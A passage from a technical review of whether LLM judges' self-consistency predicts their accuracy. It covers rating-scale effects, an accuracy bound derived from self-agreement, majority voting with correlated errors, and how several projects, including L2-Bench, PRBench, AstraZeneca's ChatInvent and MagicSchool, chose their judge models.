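Another test is to change the rating scale. Lee, Hong and Thorne (2025), in *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators*, were early to distinguish self-consistency from "inter-scale consistency", which is how well a judge's scores for the same material agree across different scales. They used two numerical scales, a scale of ordered categories and a yes-or-no scale to test judges including proprietary models and four open models with about 7 billion parameters each, such as Llama 2 and Mistral. Strong proprietary models were not necessarily consistent.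 The open models are now several generations old, so the distinction is more useful today than the results for particular judges.

Some disagreement between scales is unavoidable. A judge that gives two answers 7 and 8 out of 10 may reasonably give both answers 4 out of 5. But if it scores the first answer higher on one scale and the second higher on the other, the scale has affected its judgment.

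*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges agreed best with human graders on a scale from 0 to 5. *The Metanym Game* (2026), a benchmark in which models grade one another's work, changed the scale's anchor value from 5 to 6, 7 and 8 and measured how well each judge's scores correlated across these versions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average correlation was about 0.70 on separate aspects of quality and 0.81 on the mean of four of those aspects.

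Correlation is a suitable measure when the developer needs only a ranking, but it does not detect a uniform shift. If every score falls by two points, the correlation is still 1, even though many answers may drop below a fixed pass mark. A developer who changes the scale therefore has to set the pass mark again.

### Which changes may fairly alter a verdict

Whether a detail is irrelevant depends on what the judge is supposed to assess. A paraphrased reply that keeps the refund deadline should get the same verdict if the criterion is that the reply states the deadline, but could deserve a different one if the criterion is that it sounds friendly.

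| Change | Should the verdict stay the same? |
|---|---|
| Swapping the order of two answers | Yes |
| Changing spaces, blank lines or indentation | Yes, unless layout matters to the task, as it does in Python code |
| Paraphrasing an answer | Yes for a criterion about facts, but not always for one about tone or clarity |
| Making an answer longer or shorter with the same facts | Yes for correctness, but not always for concision |
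| Reordering the criteria or adding unrelated ones | Yes |
| Adding a rule that defines a term or sets priorities | Not always |
| Using a different rating scale | The order of the answers should stay the same, apart from new ties |
| Removing a fact that the criterion requires | No |

Context can legitimately change how a rule applies. Liao and colleagues point out that lawyers read a statute as a whole and interpret its parts so that they fit together. Suppose the refund rubric also says that a reply need not repeat information the customer has already given. A judge could fairly pass a reply that omits the deadline because the customer had quoted it. The developer should write such an exception into the rubric, since otherwise the judge may invent one.

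A new prompt can also change more than the wording, as Yagubyan's instruction to think step by step did. Before counting a changed verdict as a fault, a developer should have a person confirm that the two versions deserve the same verdict, and should check how often the verdict changes when the input stays the same. The test also needs some changes that ought to reverse the verdict, because a judge that passed everything would never change its verdict over an irrelevant detail. When GPT-4o mini rewrote FORTRESS responses so that they deserved the opposite verdict, the four RAND judges gave that verdict only half the time on average.

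## Are more self-consistent judges more accurate?

A judge must be fairly self-consistent to be highly accurate, but a fully self-consistent judge can still be wrong every time. In published comparisons, the more self-consistent judge is sometimes more accurate and sometimes less. Self-consistency and accuracy tend to rise together when the judges differ in ability, but may not when they differ in settings such as reasoning.

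### How inconsistency limits accuracy

When a judge passes a reply in one run and fails it in the next, one of the two verdicts is wrong. The highest accuracy a pass-or-fail judge can reach therefore depends on its pairwise self-agreement, s, which is the chance that two runs agree on an item.

Suppose the judge gives the correct verdict on item i with probability pᵢ, independently on each run. The judge's accuracy, A, is the average of pᵢ over all items.

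1. Two runs agree on item i if both are right or both are wrong. The probability of this is pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)², which equals (1 + (2pᵢ − 1)²) / 2.
2. Since s is the average of this probability over all items, the average of (2pᵢ − 1)² is 2s − 1.
3. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. The average of 2pᵢ − 1 is 2A − 1, so (2A − 1)² ≤ 2s − 1.
4. Taking the square root gives A ≤ (1 + √(2s − 1)) / 2.

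If two runs agree 80% of the time, √(2s − 1) is about 0.775 and accuracy cannot exceed about 89%. Step 3 also gives a lower limit, because 2A − 1 can be negative.

| Chance that two runs agree | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27.6% | 72.4% |
| 80% | 11.3% | 88.7% |
| 90% | 5.3% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 2.6% | 97.4% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

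Perfect self-consistency doesn't guarantee any accuracy. The lower limit on accuracy exists only because an unstable judge must be right some of the time, and it falls to zero as the judge becomes perfectly self-consistent. For example, a judge that passes every reply has s = 1, but its accuracy is the share of replies that deserve to pass, which could be 90% or 10%.

Reaching the upper limit also requires a judge to be equally unstable on every item. If a judge instead never changes its verdict on 60% of the items and picks at random on the other 40%, two runs still agree 80% of the time. But only half of its random verdicts are right, so its accuracy cannot exceed 80%. Yagubyan found that most changed verdicts came from a minority of items, so the practical limit is probably closer to s than to the figure in the table.

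The formula requires pairwise self-agreement (s), rather than the share of items on which all runs agree. If all three pass-or-fail runs agree on 80% of items, pairwise self-agreement is 86.7%, which allows an accuracy of up to 93%. Adding a third possible verdict, such as a tie, raises the accuracy limit only slightly, from 88.7% to 89.1% when s is 80%.

Most judges are much less accurate than their self-consistency would allow. In Norman and colleagues' test on JudgeBench, two runs of Llama 3.3 70B agreed 89.2% of the time, which would allow an accuracy of about 94%, but the judge picked the correct answer in only 66.4% of pairs. Most of its errors would remain even if it were perfectly repeatable.

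### Evidence that the two rise together

Haldar and Hockenmaier (October 2025) provide the clearest case of self-consistency and accuracy rising together. They had three open models check about 5,200 SummaC summaries against the source articles. Each judge ran three times with the same prompt at a temperature of 0.6.

The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on the consistent summaries and its accuracy on the inconsistent ones. Random guessing would score 50%.

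| Judge | Krippendorff's alpha over three runs | Accuracy of a single run | Accuracy of the majority verdict | Accuracy with sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The judges ranked in the same order on MT-Bench. Haldar and Hockenmaier used the 761 comparisons that at least two people had rated. Llama had an alpha of 0.27 across its runs and matched the human majority 55.6% of the time. The figures were 0.51 and 66.8% for the DeepSeek model, and 0.56 and 71.9% for Qwen. Even Qwen gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the comparisons.

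A similar pattern appeared across criteria. On SummEval, the DeepSeek and Qwen judges repeated their scores fairly well for coherence and factual consistency but poorly for fluency. They also agreed most with human experts on factual consistency, where alpha reached 0.73. On fluency, their agreement was sometimes below chance.

The comparison covers only three models, and Qwen 3 is newer and generally more capable than Llama 3.1. Greater ability could improve both self-consistency and accuracy without either causing the other. Instability alone does not explain Llama's low accuracy. A judge with an alpha of 0.33 on pass-or-fail verdicts could still reach an accuracy of at least 79%, with the exact limit depending on how evenly it uses the two verdicts. Llama scored about 20 points below that.

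A developer can improve self-consistency without improving the judge by turning sampling off, as in the last column. Each judge should then repeat its verdicts almost perfectly, but none became more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning sampling off hurts performance, but the evidence is thin because the drops of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than the standard deviation between single runs. The results show that Llama could be almost perfectly repeatable and still score only 58.4%.

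Norman and colleagues tested many more judges, so their tables allow a broader check, though they did not report this comparison. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the judges in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. The rank correlation between test–retest agreement and Cohen's kappa with the correct labels is 0.37 for the 17 judges on JudgeBench and 0.02 on MT-Bench.

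One judge, Qwen 3 8B, accounts for much of the weakness of the correlation on JudgeBench. It often picked an answer because of its position, and it was the most self-consistent of the 17 judges but had the second-lowest kappa. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.62, which suggests that the more self-consistent of the other judges do tend to be more accurate. But a developer who had tested only self-consistency would not have known to exclude Qwen 3 8B, because it would have looked as good as Claude Opus 4.6.

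| Judge, on JudgeBench | Agreement between two runs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 97.9% | 64.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.4% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.2% | 66.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 87.8% | 86.8% |

On MT-Bench there was less variation in accuracy to predict. The 17 judges' kappa values ranged from 0.38 to 0.51, compared with 0.28 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. People also disagree about many of MT-Bench's pairs. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's subset, the human raters had an alpha of only 0.48. When the labels are this uncertain, it is hard to distinguish better judges from worse ones.

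### Evidence that they come apart

*LifeSearch*, published in October 2026, offers the most direct comparison for current judges because it measured self-consistency and accuracy on the same items. Researchers at Tencent took one AI-written report for each of 20 research tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. Two or three experts marked each report against its rubric, which gave 402 pass-or-fail labels. The experts initially disagreed on 65 of the criteria and settled those by discussion. Each of 11 judge configurations then graded the same reports three times.

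| Judge | Reasoning | Temperature | All-run agreement | Accuracy of a single run | Accuracy of the majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 0 | 98.8% | 84.25% | 84.33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | Default | 94.5% | 84.00% | 84.33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 0 | 98.0% | 83.50% | 83.33% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | High | Default | 94.8% | 82.42% | 82.34% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | High | 0 | 94.8% | 81.43% | 81.34% |
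| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | High | Default | 91.3% | 81.43% | 81.84% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Low | 0 | 94.0% | 80.10% | 80.10% |
| GPT-5.5 | High | Default | 95.3% | 79.35% | 79.10% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Off | 0 | 97.0% | 78.61% | 78.61% |
| GPT-5.5 | Off | 0 | 98.8% | 75.95% | 76.37% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Off | 0 | 99.0% | 75.62% | 75.62% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash without reasoning was the most self-consistent configuration, at 99.0%, but also the least accurate. The researchers chose Gemini 3.1 Pro with low reasoning, which was 98.8% self-consistent, a difference of one criterion out of 402. Its majority verdicts were correct on 35 more criteria than Flash's.

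Little of Flash's error came from instability. Its majority verdict was wrong on 98 criteria, but its three runs disagreed on only four, so it gave the same wrong verdict all three times on at least 94. The Gemini 3.1 Pro configuration that the researchers chose did so on at least 58.

Across the whole table, the rank correlation between self-consistency and accuracy is about −0.3. With 11 configurations, a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance. The configurations are also only four models under various settings, and the settings explain most of the pattern. The correlation is therefore not evidence that stable judges are worse.

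Reasoning made the judges more accurate but less self-consistent. With the temperature fixed at 0, switching DeepSeek from no reasoning to high reasoning raised accuracy by 2.8 points and lowered all-run agreement by 2.2 points. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, accuracy rose by 6.8 points and agreement fell by 4.2 points, but the temperature also changed. Reasoning probably helps a judge check a report against the criterion, but it also gives the runs more chances to diverge.

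Temperature affected self-consistency but had almost no effect on accuracy. Setting it to 0 raised all-run agreement by 3.5 points for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek with high reasoning. DeepSeek's accuracy didn't change, and Gemini's fell by half a point, or two criteria. A developer who chose the temperature by self-consistency alone would therefore get a more repeatable judge but not a more accurate one, and using the same method to choose the reasoning setting would lead them to the less accurate judge.

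Small differences in accuracy are not meaningful either. If the criteria were independent, the 95% interval around an accuracy of 84% would be about ±3.6 points, and the true uncertainty is larger because the criteria come from only 20 reports. The three Gemini 3.1 Pro configurations are therefore indistinguishable in accuracy. The experts also initially disagreed on 16% of the criteria, which suggests that some of the remaining "errors" are debatable.

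*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (September 2026) reports a wider gap for two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Both models scored 300 answers on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same answers.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
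| Average overscoring | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Llama was more self-consistent than Qwen, but its scores were further from the human scores. The correlation between Llama's scores and the human ones was 0.28, so Llama's scores account for less than a tenth of the variation in the human scores. Subtracting 23 points from every Llama score would not change this correlation. On mathematics questions, Llama's correlation was only 0.03, while Qwen's was 0.51.

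The problem may be smaller than the low correlations suggest. All the answers came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, a tiny model by current standards, so most were probably poor and hard to rank. But this would not explain the large average distances. Noisy human scores would not explain them either, since the nine raters had an average correlation of 0.97 with one another, which is remarkably high for people grading open-ended answers.

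*Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports a more extreme result on a harder task, in which a judge marked and categorized passages in AI-generated stories written for five African communities. The researchers compared the marked passages using an F1 score, which is 1 when two sets of passages match exactly and 0 when they have nothing in common. Two runs of the judge had an average score of 0.78 when compared with each other. The judge scored only 0.08 for Hausa and 0.07 for Xhosa when compared with human annotations under a strict standard, and 0.20 and 0.17 with credit for partial matches. The human annotators also agreed with one another less than the judge agreed with itself, so even a good judge could not have matched them closely.

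### Whether a repeated verdict is more likely to be right

Self-consistency might show which of a judge's verdicts are more likely to be correct, even if it does not show which judge is more accurate. A developer could then trust the verdicts that never change and have a person check the rest.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this idea on a large scale in July 2026, though with models that were answering questions, not judging answers. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course collected 265,000 responses by asking models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family questions from two sets, 50 times per question. The sets were GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, which has competition mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

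For each question, Ding recorded the share of responses that gave the most common answer and whether that answer was correct. The rank correlation between the two was positive for every model and prompt, but only 0.20 to 0.59. Agreement is therefore a real but weak sign of correctness. The table shows the results for GPQA. The GPT-4.1 row and the first GPT-4.1 mini row use the same questions, but not all the rows do.

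| Model | Average share giving the most common answer | Most common answer correct | Wrong when at least 80% of responses agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 79% | 58% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 50% |

GPT-4.1 was the most self-consistent model but slightly less accurate than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. On 77% of the questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's responses agreed, but nearly half of those agreed answers were wrong. In a smaller check of three Claude models, Claude Opus 4.7 was the most self-consistent, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered more questions correctly (63% against 58%). That check used only 48 questions, so the difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

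Some of the agreement was unrelated to the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the four options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions, compared with 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models also chose option D less often than the others, whatever it contained. A model can therefore repeat a letter many times because of where the option appears rather than what it contains, much like a judge with position bias.

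The answer format also mattered. Agreement predicted correctness better on AIME than on GPQA under every model and prompt. Wrong answers on AIME often scatter because mistaken calculations can lead to hundreds of different numbers, while GPQA questions have only three wrong options. A pass-or-fail judge has only one possible wrong verdict, so its agreement may be even weaker evidence. In *LifeSearch*, at least 94 of the 398 unanimous verdicts from Gemini 3.5 Flash were wrong, which fits this expectation.

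Wrong answers can agree because a model has a stable preference for one mistake. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the GPT-4.1 data to measure how much of the agreement this explains. They used some of the runs to estimate the model's preferences among the wrong answers to each question, then simulated independent responses with those preferences and compared them with a run they had left out. The simulations reproduced 81–93% of the agreement among wrong answers on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. In a separate experiment with five open models, they reproduced nearly all of it. These results show that repeated sampling from the same model will usually produce the same mistake again, but they don't show where the preferences come from.

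### What a majority vote cannot remove

A judge makes two kinds of error. On some items it usually gives the right verdict but occasionally gives the wrong one, and a majority vote over several runs removes most of these errors. On other items it usually gives the wrong verdict, perhaps because it misreads the criterion. Voting makes the judge less accurate on those items because it removes the occasional correct verdict.

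Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on each of 80 items and 10% of the time on each of the other 20. A single run is 74% accurate. A majority vote over three runs is right 97.2% of the time on each of the 80 items and 2.8% on each of the 20, so accuracy rises to 78.3%. With more runs, accuracy approaches 80% but never exceeds it.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports results much like this example. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, graded coding work by AI agents nine times. On 80.2% of the criteria, most of its nine verdicts were correct, and a vote over seven of them was right 99.6% of the time. On the other 19.8%, a single verdict was right 10.5% of the time, a vote over three was right 6.5% of the time, and a vote over all nine was never right. That last result is true by definition, because the researchers grouped the criteria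 by whether most of the nine verdicts were correct. But the drop from 10.5% to 6.5% still shows that when a judge is usually wrong on a criterion, voting makes it wrong more often. Overall accuracy can even rise with the first few votes and then fall, if the judge is wrong only slightly more often than it is right on some criteria.

Voting helps least when a judge is already self-consistent. Researchers use a correlation, ρ, to measure how far repeated votes share their errors. It is 0 if an error in one run makes an error in another run on the same item no more likely, and 1 if the runs are always right or wrong together. For pass-or-fail verdicts, 1 − s = 2A(1 − A)(1 − ρ), where A is the judge's accuracy and s is the rate at which two of its runs agree. If a judge is 80% accurate and two of its runs agree 98% of the time, ρ is about 0.94, so extra runs add almost no independent information.

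*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* measured this correlation on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges. At a temperature of 0.7, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen 3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. The paper also gives a formula for the accuracy of a vote when errors are correlated. On LLMBar, the formula's predictions were typically within a point of the observed results, while predictions that assumed independent errors were typically off by about eight points.

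According to the formula, a vote over five runs of a judge that is 80% accurate would reach 94.2% accuracy if the errors were independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.68, the vote reaches only 80.8%, and with a correlation of 0.95 it stays at 80.0%.

Observed gains have been correspondingly small. In *LifeSearch*, voting over three runs added at most 0.42 points, or fewer than two criteria. It helped four configurations, hurt four and left three unchanged, so the researchers decided to run their chosen judge only once per report. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, voting over three identical requests changed four models' accuracy by −0.40 to +0.41 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier found larger gains of 1.2 to 2.5 points, as expected from judges whose verdicts changed much more often.

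Votes from different judges are less alike, but they are still not independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.21 in a panel of ten judges. At that level, ten votes carry about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Among the most accurate judges, the average correlation was 0.56, even though they came from different companies. The best results came from panels that mixed leading commercial models with open ones. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) similarly found that, in answering questions, extra samples help when they can be checked, for example by running code, but otherwise tend to reinforce misconceptions the samples share.

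Finding a judge's systematic errors takes labels, but even a modest labeled set can reveal a lot. In Zhu's study of Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge, Zhu knew which points each science answer contained. Haiku marked 10.4% of the missing points as present and 0.1% of the present points as missing. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. A developer with these results would know that the judge is too lenient and which five lines to rewrite first.

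## How have developers chosen their judges in practice?

Four teams have described how they chose a judge. Each tested judges on its own material, but a different criterion decided each choice. *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of a judge for Oxford University Press's benchmark of how well models support the teaching of English as a second language. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) covers the drug company AstraZeneca's choice of a judge for ChatInvent, its AI assistant for designing molecules. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) covers the data company Scale AI's choice of a judge for legal and financial questions. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the judges that monitor MagicSchool, a set of AI tools for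 schools.

| Project | Judges compared | Items checked by people | Repeated runs | What decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English teaching | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 | 326 criteria | Three, on 76 criteria | Accuracy, stability and cost together |
| Drug design | GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, Llama 3.1 70B | 30 questions, four scores each | Three, on the same questions | Agreement with experts |
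| Law and finance | o4-mini, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 101 tasks, two answers each | None reported | Cost |
| School tools | Models including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 570 invented failures | Up to five, as part of normal use | Fewest flags, once the judge caught severe failures |

### L2-Bench and the judge that never changed its verdict

L2-Bench tests models on writing lesson plans, giving feedback on students' work and similar tasks, and a judge marks each response against a list of criteria. Edgell and colleagues varied both the judge model and its prompt. Some prompts included an expert's answer, and some had the judge write out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

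L2-Bench's developers measured accuracy on 326 criteria that teachers and other education professionals had marked. When the prompt included an expert answer and asked only for a verdict, DeepSeek V3.2 matched the majority of raters on 91.1% of the criteria and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 90.2%, a difference of three criteria. Every judge did worse when the prompt asked for written reasoning and included worked examples. In *LifeSearch*, by contrast, turning on a model's built-in reasoning raised accuracy. The L2-Bench judges could already use up to 1,024 reasoning tokens, so the written reasoning may have added little.

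The stability test was much smaller. Four models, now including Kimi K2.5, marked each of 76 criteria from five tasks three times under each prompt. The table shows the share of criteria on which all three runs agreed.

| Judge | Expert answer, bare verdict | Expert answer, reasoning first | No expert answer, bare verdict | No expert answer, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.1% | 96.1% | 90.8% |
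| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 86.8% | 93.4% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94.7% | 80.3% | 89.5% | 76.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7% | 72.4% | 72.4% | 85.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 with the first prompt was the only one of the 16 configurations to repeat every verdict. Even if the 76 criteria were independent, a perfect result would be compatible with a true repeat rate of about 95%, and these criteria came from only five tasks. Kimi K2.5 missed a perfect score by one criterion and DeepSeek by four. If Sonnet and DeepSeek were equally stable, there would be a one-in-eight chance of all four changes falling on the same judge.

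The evidence about prompts is stronger. The four models averaged 97.7% with the first prompt and between 83% and 88% with each of the others. A developer who tested the models with a single poor prompt could have rejected Kimi K2.5 for a fault that a better prompt almost removes.

Edgell and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 because it was nearly as accurate as DeepSeek, fully stable in the test, and cheap. Sonnet cost about $0.003 per task and DeepSeek about $0.002. Grading the 27,000 responses in the benchmark's first results would cost about $81 with Sonnet and $54 with DeepSeek, so the price difference is very unlikely to have decided the choice.

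Two details weaken the case slightly. The stability test used each model's default temperature, but the final judge runs at temperature 0, so the 100% result comes from a different configuration. The paper also gives two values for the chosen judge's kappa with the human majority. The main text reports 0.746 for Sonnet, but the appendix lists that figure for DeepSeek and 0.719 for Sonnet.

Claude Opus 4.7 came first on the benchmark, so Edgell and colleagues checked whether a judge from another company would give the same verdicts. Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek agreed on 92.3% of the 326 criteria, with a kappa of 0.764. The researchers then compared the judges' pass rates for 11 teaching competencies, such as planning lessons and giving feedback. The rank correlation was only 0.196, so the judges largely disagreed about which competencies were strongest.

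Edgell and colleagues explain that the pass rates were close together, so a few changed verdicts could change their order. This is plausible because the judges disagreed on about 25 criteria and each competency had only about 30. With 11 competencies, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.46 to 0.71, which rules out very little. But L2-Bench also reports each model's strengths and weaknesses by competency, and high agreement on single criteria doesn't show that another judge would produce the same profile. The check also can't show whether another judge would rank the nine tested models in the same order, because all the responses in it came from Sonnet 4.6 itself.

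### AstraZeneca: agreement with experts

Granqvist and colleagues had five experts score ChatInvent's answers to 30 questions for completeness, relevance, clear structure and adherence to the assistant's intended role. Each candidate judge then scored the same answers three times.

The researchers assessed self-consistency using Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among several runs, corrected for chance. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.92, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.91 and GPT-5 0.76. GPT-5 was least consistent when judging whether the assistant had kept to its role. The experts also disagreed most on that criterion, with one marking a single answer as falling short and another marking 13. The criterion was probably vague, but the other models still applied it more consistently than GPT-5.

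The developers chose Gemini because its majority verdicts had the highest overall agreement with the experts' verdicts. GPT-5 had the lowest agreement on all four measures. Claude scored higher than Gemini on some measures, but its content filter blocked two of the 30 questions, probably because they involved drug-like molecules and chemical reactions. A self-consistency score can hide this practical problem because it covers only the items the model judges.

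Gemini differed from the expert majority on 16 of 120 scores, always by one step on a three-step scale. It was stricter than the experts in all seven disagreements on completeness and more generous in all four on structure. It rated an answer that was only an error message as clearly structured, because of the rubric's instruction to ignore the content.

Granqvist and colleagues then added expert-scored examples to Gemini's prompt. On ten questions they had held back, its average alignment with the experts rose from 0.80 to 0.86. A score counted as one point if it matched the experts' and half a point if it was one step off, so the gain was 2.5 points out of 40, which could be due to chance. Changing the prompt created a new configuration, and the paper reports no rerun test for it. They measured the kappa of 0.91 before this change, but went on to use the revised judge.

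### PRBench: the cheapest judge that matched the experts

Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three judges grade answers to 101 legal and financial tasks. They averaged each judge's agreement with the two experts and compared that average with the experts' agreement with each other.

| Grader | Average Cohen's kappa with an expert |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 |
| The other expert | 0.589 |
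| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 |

PRBench treated GPT-4.1 and o4-mini as equals and chose o4-mini because it cost less. Cost matters more here than in L2-Bench because PRBench's first results required about 1.16 million verdicts, with 19,356 criteria applied to 20 models three times each.

The comparison doesn't report how often each judge repeated its own verdicts. But o4-mini matched the experts as well as they matched each other, which a very unstable judge could not have done unless the experts were equally unpredictable. The omission matters more to someone who wants to know whether a particular answer would get the same grade again.

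### MagicSchool: a flag only when every run fails

MagicSchool runs 21 separate checks on its AI tools' responses, for problems such as unsafe advice, excessive praise and text that stops abruptly. Staff review the responses the judges flag. Real failures are rare, so most of the flagged responses came to be false alarms. A second model re-examined about 140,000 reported failures from six months of checks and did not confirm 94% of them. In another case, a supplier upgraded a judge model and the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in one day. Staff had to investigate to establish that the judge had changed rather than the product.

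Rohlfs and colleagues responded by choosing a model, a rubric and a number of runs for each check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 now handles 12 checks, mostly on tone, writing and teaching. GPT-5.4 handles eight, many of them on structure or mathematics, and Claude Haiku 4.5 handles one. Sixteen checks use three to five runs of the same judge and flag a response only if every run fails it.

The process stops at the first pass, which keeps the number of runs low. Before the change, a single run failed 7.7% of test cases on average. At that rate, a check that allows up to five runs would average at most about 1.3 runs per response.

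This rule reverses the one in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, which passes a case only if every trial succeeds. Reversing it removes false alarms caused by unstable verdicts. If a judge wrongly fails a good response 20% of the time, and its runs are independent, all five runs will fail it in about one of every 3,000 sets of five. But a judge that wrongly fails the response every time will still flag it. MagicSchool's check for incomplete answers used five runs, and all 20 of its remaining flags on the test cases were false.

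Requiring unanimity can also hide real failures. If each run catches a particular failure 90% of the time, five independent runs will all catch it only 59% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues therefore made avoiding missed failures the first criterion in their selection rule. For the most serious checks, a configuration had to catch every case in a set of severe failures. For the others, it needed a catch rate the team considered adequate. Among the configurations that qualified, the team preferred the one that flagged the fewest of 2,482 test cases, then the cheapest, then the one that changed the rubric least.

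| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the test cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real failures among them | 24 | 43 |
| False alarms | 3,978 | 45 |
| Share of flags that were real | 0.6% | 48.9% |

False alarms fell by 99%. The number of real failures found also rose, so the new configurations caught at least 19 that the old ones had missed. That rise must come from the new models or rubrics, because repeating runs and requiring more failing verdicts can only reduce the number of flags. The team introduced the new models, new rubrics and repeated runs together, so it is unclear how much of the drop in false alarms came from the repeated runs.

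The evidence on missed failures is narrower. The severe set contained 570 invented responses, with 12 to 79 for each check, and people confirmed that each one had an obvious fault. The new judges caught all of them, while the old ones had caught between 73.3% and 100%, depending on the check. For the check with only 12 cases, a perfect score could still come from a true catch rate as low as 73.5%. The team also removed borderline cases, so the result is little evidence of how well the new judges catch subtler failures, which are the ones a judge is most likely to catch in some runs and miss in others.

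### Two proposed procedures

Norman and colleagues turned their study of 21 judges into a five-step protocol for use before deployment. Only the third step measures self-consistency.

| Step | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha beside the raw agreement with human labels | Accuracy, corrected for chance |
| Show each pair of answers in both orders | Position bias |
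| Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0 with caching off | Self-consistency |
| Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness | Whether the judge's accuracy carries over to different material |
| If test–retest reliability is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 | Whether a stable judge is repeating a bias |

Their own data support using two benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. A developer who had seen only the MT-Bench result would have preferred it to GPT-5.4, whose JudgeBench kappa was more than twice as high.

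Norman and colleagues are right to correct for chance, but they overstate how much difference it makes. On MT-Bench, they found that judges that agreed with people about 85% of the time had a kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to judges and people agreeing by chance a third of the time, but that chance rate would give a kappa of about 0.78. Much of the gap probably arises because the 85% figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them.

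The cutoff in the last step is also awkward. Gemini 2.5 Flash fails the step on MT-Bench, where its test–retest figure was 0.988. On JudgeBench the figure was 0.915, so the step would not apply there, however biased the judge was. A limit on position bias for every judge would make more sense, since the second step already measures it. The protocol specifies what to measure, but it sets no minimum accuracy, so it doesn't determine which judge developers should choose.

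*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google published a three-part audit in October 2026. In the first part, the developer scores the same output several times and calculates the variance. Google treats high variance as a sign that the rubric is ambiguous. The rubric is a useful first thing to suspect, but the model may be at fault, as GPT-5's results at AstraZeneca suggest.

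The second part compares the judge with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance, such as kappa, to guard against lenient judges. If 95 of 100 responses are good, a judge that passes everything is right 95% of the time but has a kappa of zero. Google's *Build an expert judge*, a guide for web developers, adds that experts should first refine the rubric until they agree with one another, and warns that a judge cannot be more aligned than the people who built it. In both L2-Bench and the AstraZeneca study, however, judges agreed with the human majority more closely than individual people agreed with each other. A majority vote removes some of the noise in individual ratings, so disagreement between raters does not strictly limit how closely a judge can match the majority.

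In the third part, the developer uses a separate judge for each criterion, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy, and runs at least two different models on the same output. Comparing the models' judgments measures agreement between judges, which is neither self-consistency nor accuracy, but disagreements still show which outputs a person should check.

### When self-consistency should decide

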